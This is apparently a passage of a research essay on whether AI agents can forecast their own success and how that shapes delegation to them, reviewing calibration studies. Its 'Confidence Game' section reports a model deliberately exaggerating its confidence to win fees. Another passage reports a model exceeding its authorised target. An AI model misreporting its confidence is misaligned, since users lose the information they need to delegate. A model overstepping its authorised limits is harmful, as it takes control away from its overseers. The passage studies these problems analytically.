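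A single forecast is hard to judge, since a task with an 80% chance of success will sometimes fail. Over many tasks, researchers can check calibration, or whether forecasts match success rates. The simplest measure of this is overconfidence, the average forecast minus the actual success rate. Researchers usually measure discrimination, or how well forecasts separate successes from failures, with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

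The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A model that completes 60% of its tasks and forecasts 60% every time scores 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model with the same success rate that scores above 0.24 would have done better by forecasting 60% every time.

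### What a warning is worth

Suppose an AI would complete 60 of 100 tasks. It flags 24 of the 40 tasks it would fail, and also 6 of the 60 it would complete. A person takes the 30 flagged tasks and completes 70% of them, or 21. The AI completes 54 of the 70 tasks it keeps, so together they complete 75, compared with 60 for the AI alone.

The AI would have completed only 6 of the 30 flagged tasks, so the total rises as long as she succeeds at more than 20% of them, though she has to find time for all 30.

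An equally able but overconfident model might flag only four of its failures and none of its successes. The person would complete 2.8 of those four on average, for a total of about 63. The overconfidence is easy to correct if the model ranks the tasks in the same order as the first model. Suppose the first model flags every task with a forecast below 50%, and the second model's forecasts are 30 points higher around that threshold. If the second model flags every task below 80%, it will pick out the same 30 tasks and bring the total back to 75.

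Moving the threshold can't correct poor discrimination. If a model's forecasts look the same for the tasks it fails and the tasks it completes, then 30 flags will cover about 12 failures and 18 successes. The AI will complete 42 of the tasks it keeps and the person 21 of hers, which gives 63 again. Raising the threshold would send her more tasks without improving the selection.

The first model in this example discriminates well, since its flags correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86 under the bell-curve assumptions behind *d′*. If the AUROC were 0.64, 30 flags would cover about 16 failures and 14 successes, and the total would be about 67.

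### Forecasts on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no better at forecasting, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they would succeed at.

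The test ran with the models' hidden reasoning turned off, because a reasoning model can solve a short task when asked to estimate its chances of success. This ensured that the models made their estimates before working on the task. But a user has no reason to object if a model works out half the answer first, as long as it does so quickly and cheaply. The results may therefore understate how useful a reasoning model's warnings could be on short tasks.

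In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. Before each decision, it saw the results of the contracts it had already accepted. Half the contracts were within its ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

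GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, in effect moving its threshold. Its profit rose, although its discrimination did not improve. The profit from moving the threshold still depends on discrimination. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a model with an AUROC of 0.64 that accepted half the contracts would take about 60% of the ones it could do and 40% of the rest, and would earn 10 cents per contract out of a possible 50.

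All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own forecasts, and they were somewhat risk-averse. Their mistakes came mainly from forecasts that were too high. Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 much longer tasks, which took an agent up to about 15 minutes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects. Before an agent began, a second copy of the same model read the task and the code, without running or changing anything, and estimated the agent's chance of success. Other copies estimated it after seeing the finished work.

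| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | AUROC before | Estimate after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Their Brier scores before the task (0.33, 0.77 and 0.34) were worse than they would have got by predicting their average success rate for every task (0.23, 0.17 and 0.20). They were also poor at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are so wide that even the discrimination scores of 0.62 and 0.64 could be little or no better than guessing.

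Seeing the finished work didn't improve the models' estimates. The AUROC was slightly lower afterwards for all three models, though none of the differences is reliable on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task was. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would need to know an exact setting name. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing neat code, but the code failed.

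Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced the overconfidence, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad work. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that adjusts raw forecasts to match past success rates, worked better. It cut the average gap between estimates and success rates from 42 points to one. But it doesn't change how the estimates rank the tasks, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates were near 35%, so they would give a user little help in deciding which tasks to keep.

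Getting a second opinion from another company's model wouldn't have helped much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work started on whether the task would succeed, but when they agreed, they were right only 13% of the time.

### Confidence during a task

A late warning can still save time, so both studies also collected estimates during the work. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models after every step of 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which improved discrimination at first. But it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated a little better as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models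 did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in average confidence. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was by then too pessimistic. The difference may arise because Barkan's models rated their own progress, while Kaddour's were separate copies reviewing another agent's work. The models and tasks also differed.

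The growing doubt was mostly useless as a warning because it was about as strong on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. A user who stopped the agent when its estimate fell would have stopped many runs that were going to succeed, as well as ones that were going to fail. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict how much more they would need to spend to finish a task, and to alert the user when they were unlikely to finish. Predictions from five frontier models were consistently too optimistic, and the models kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness.

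### Questions, small models and newer models

Forecasting a long task seems to be much harder for a model than rating an answer it has already given. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured confidence in answers to questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 74.5% right with a Brier score of 0.149, better than the 0.19 it would have got by giving 74.5% confidence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test. On Kaddour's coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts were worse than a constant forecast.

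*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this wider research and describes models as generally weak to moderate at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Some commercial models have done better than people on particular tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, though often in samples of fewer than 50. The review also reports that long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its confidence less informative. These findings give little reason to expect a language model to delegate as well as the image classifier did.

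More recent tests have found smaller errors in stronger models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models for forecasts on 100 command-line tasks, such as configuring a server, and ran each task 32 times. One of the models, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest with downloadable weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast | Brier score |
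|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 0.40 |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, far less than the models in Kaddour's study. But the tasks were also easier for it. It succeeded 73% of the time, so it couldn't have been overconfident by more than 27 points. On a harder set, where it succeeded 62% of the time, it was overconfident by 15 points.

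The forecasts would be a poor guide to which model to use. Qwen3.5-9B forecast a higher chance of success than Tmax-9B did, but succeeded less often. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

A fixed discount for overconfidence wouldn't work across models, and some models' forecasts may need to be corrected upward instead. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own scores by about 20 points, while Claude Opus 5 underrated its own. In the main experiments, with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, forecasts of running time tended to be too high. A person who used such a forecast in Mollick's rule would overestimate how long delegation takes and might keep a task she should hand over.

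OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related test of what models did when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to work on in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI presents this as a reason to delegate with more confidence in the model's judgement. The result does give good reason to expect less damage when someone hands over the wrong task, but a model can stay within its limits and still accept a task it will fail, without warning the user. No one seems to have published success forecasts for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

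Users may also have to ask for a warning to get one. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave six open-weight models unanswerable questions along with fabricated evidence. When told to decide first whether a question was answerable, the models labelled these questions unanswerable 90% of the time, even when given the most evidence. After doing so, they committed to an answer only 4 times in 910. Without that instruction they often committed to an answer, and two models always did. A company could build the instruction into its software so that users don't have to remember to ask.

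### Letting the AI divide the work

An AI that can estimate its chances of success could also assign the tasks itself. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 196 people, who each classified 20 distorted photographs of things like dogs and aeroplanes. Their system combined a classifier with a second model, trained on earlier participants' answers to predict which images people get right. The system passed an image to a person when the second model was more confident than the classifier.

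| | Images chosen by the AI | Images chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 4.63 |

People were more accurate because the AI had sent them images that people are good at, so the 17-point difference doesn't mean that they became more skilled. The better test is the combined accuracy of the person and the AI, which was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

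These figures imply that the AI handed about 17% of the images to people. It would have got 60% of those right, so if each handover had been a warning that the AI would fail, most of the warnings would have been false alarms. Handing the images over still improved the system's results because people did even better on them. A success forecast gives only the AI's chance of being right, so the user has to estimate her own.

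A third group received the same kind of images without knowing that an AI had chosen them. They were about as accurate and as satisfied as the people who knew, so the benefit seems to come from getting suitable work. Hemmer and colleagues argue that people also performed better because they were more confident in their ability. But participants rated their confidence after classifying the images, so finding them easy could have raised it. The study took about ten minutes, which is too short to show how people would feel about having an AI assign all their work.

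A warning leaves the choice with a person, who may know about a deadline or a privacy rule that the AI has no record of. That person can also ignore the warning, with or without good reason. A system that assigns tasks acts on every estimate, so poor estimates lead directly to poor allocation. Such a system also needs records of how well people do on the tasks, which are easy to collect for thousands of similar photographs but scarce for contracts or research plans. A warning is the safer use of a forecast for now, because language models have been bad at forecasting their success on long tasks.

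### When the AI gains from being chosen

The forecasts so far were wrong because the models estimated badly. A model could also estimate well but report something else. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this possibility with a two-round game. In each round, a user has a task worth 1 point. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5 points, or pay an AI agent 0.1 points to attempt it. The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. It observes whether the task is easy or hard, reports high or low confidence, and collects the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails.

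If the person delegating could trust the agent's report, she would delegate easy tasks, for an average payoff of 0.75, and keep hard ones, for 0.5. But she doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is, and she sees how well it does only when she delegates.

Mathematically, honest reporting is impossible for an agent that wants to maximise its fees. Suppose the user believed every report was honest. If the agent failed after a confident report, she would blame bad luck, because even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent would therefore lose nothing by exaggerating, so it would exaggerate.

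How much the agent exaggerates its confidence depends on its reputation. If the user trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task. If one failure would lose her trust, it claims high confidence on every hard task when the current fee matters enough compared with the next one, and on only some of them otherwise. The agent can also gain by hiding its confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

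Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. They told it the true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentive, not a poor estimate. Across 4,000 decisions, it reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. It exaggerated less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate.

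Exaggeration on this scale can make the report useless. If half the tasks were easy, the agent would succeed on about 60% of those for which it reported high confidence, compared with 85% if it reported honestly. Delegating is worthwhile only at a slightly higher success rate than 60%, so a user who knew how the agent behaved would do better to ignore the report and do every task herself. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, across the situations they studied, a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. Knowing how the agent reports would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

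In a further test, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and it got 73% right. Inside the game, its overconfidence roughly doubled, from about 10 percentage points to 19. The incentive also made its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it. A user therefore couldn't undo the exaggeration just by raising the threshold.

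These results show what a model does when it has such an incentive, but not whether the models people use have one. The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that its report need not match the truth and that it should maximise its payoff. The user was simulated by a calculation, and real users might react to a failure more harshly or more forgivingly. Other models may refuse to mislead the user.

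### How training could discourage warnings

Training might give a model a similar incentive without any such prompt. Suppose the model gets one point for completing a task and nothing for either a failure or a warning. On a task with a 10% chance of success, trying earns 0.1 points on average and warning earns none, so training favours trying, however small the chance of success. If a warning earned 0.3 points, the model would score higher by warning whenever the chance was below 30%. But if a warning earned 0.9 points, the model would score higher by warning instead of trying even on tasks it could complete 85% of the time.

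Training on users' approval could have the same effect if people prefer a confident assistant to a hesitant one. Liu and colleagues list training on human feedback among the likely causes of overconfidence, along with long tasks and training data in which failure and uncertainty rarely appear. The evidence is indirect, since neither Barkan nor Kaddour compared models that differed only in their training. It is therefore uncertain how much of the overconfidence on long tasks comes from training rewards and how much from the difficulty of predicting how such tasks will turn out.

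Developers could reward models directly for accurate forecasts. With a reward based on the Brier score, a model does best by reporting its true chance of success, just as people did best by stating their real beliefs under the scoring rule described earlier. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains small agents this way on household chores in a text-based game. Before training, the agents' confidence in the first few steps already separated easier tasks from harder ones fairly well (AUROC about 0.83), but it was much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task (0.61 or below). Choosing what to delegate mainly requires telling easier tasks from harder ones, so training may have a better starting point than the results for long coding tasks suggest. Lin and colleagues also found that training can improve an agent's warnings about its budget.

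The reward would have to apply to the forecast alone. If the model were also rewarded whenever the user handed over the task, it would again have an incentive to exaggerate its ability.

### False alarms

A model can also warn too often, and users who keep getting needless warnings are likely to stop reading them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects users' accounts of delegation that went wrong, and its categories include both agents that ask for help too often and agents that don't ask when they should.

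Sometimes people would be right to ignore the flags. In the example at the start of this section, 24 of the 30 flags were correct. Suppose a new model succeeds at 95 of the 100 tasks but still flags 60% of its failures and 10% of its successes, which comes to three failures and nine or ten successes. The AI would now complete about 76% of the flagged tasks, compared with 70% for the person, so she should ignore the flags and delegate everything. Most flags are now false alarms because failures are so rare, even though the warnings are as accurate as before when measured by *d′*.

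The threshold therefore has to change when the model improves, so that it flags only the tasks that the person is still likely to do better than the model. Otherwise, she may learn to dismiss every warning, including the ones that matter. Showing her the forecast as well as the flag would help, since 65% and 5% call for different responses. An employer could also report how often past flags were right, which needs only the outcomes of flagged tasks that someone delegated anyway.

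### Whether warnings change what people hand over

No study seems to have shown people a language model's success forecasts before they chose which tasks to delegate, and then scored their choices. Hemmer's participants could not choose which images they got, and the user in Arghal's game was simulated. Spitzer's experiment came closest. It let people look up an AI's accuracy on similar cases, but those figures came from past results, not from the AI's own forecasts. In the traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, lessons combined with recommendations about when to rely on the AI worked no better than the lessons alone.

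Warnings may have only a modest effect, because they have to change what a person believes about the AI, and people revise such beliefs slowly. Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs about the AI influenced delegation least in the picture task, where people already delegated a lot. Warnings may therefore have the least effect on tasks people delegate out of habit.

A warning also helps only if it adds to what the person can already tell. Suppose the AI correctly flags 24 tasks, but the person would have kept 20 of them for herself anyway because they looked too hard for the AI. The AI's discrimination score counts all 24 flags, but only four can improve her choices. A model with mediocre discrimination could still be quite useful if it caught the failures people tend to miss, which are on tasks that look easy.

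An experiment could measure this by showing half the participants real forecasts and the other half the same numbers shuffled among the tasks. Both groups would see the same number of warnings, so a higher *d′* in the first group would have to come from the information in the forecasts, not from a general increase in caution. With an AUROC of 0.64, though, people who followed every flag in the earlier example would complete only about four more tasks in a hundred than people who followed shuffled flags. A first study would do better to use tasks on which the model's forecasts are already known to discriminate well.
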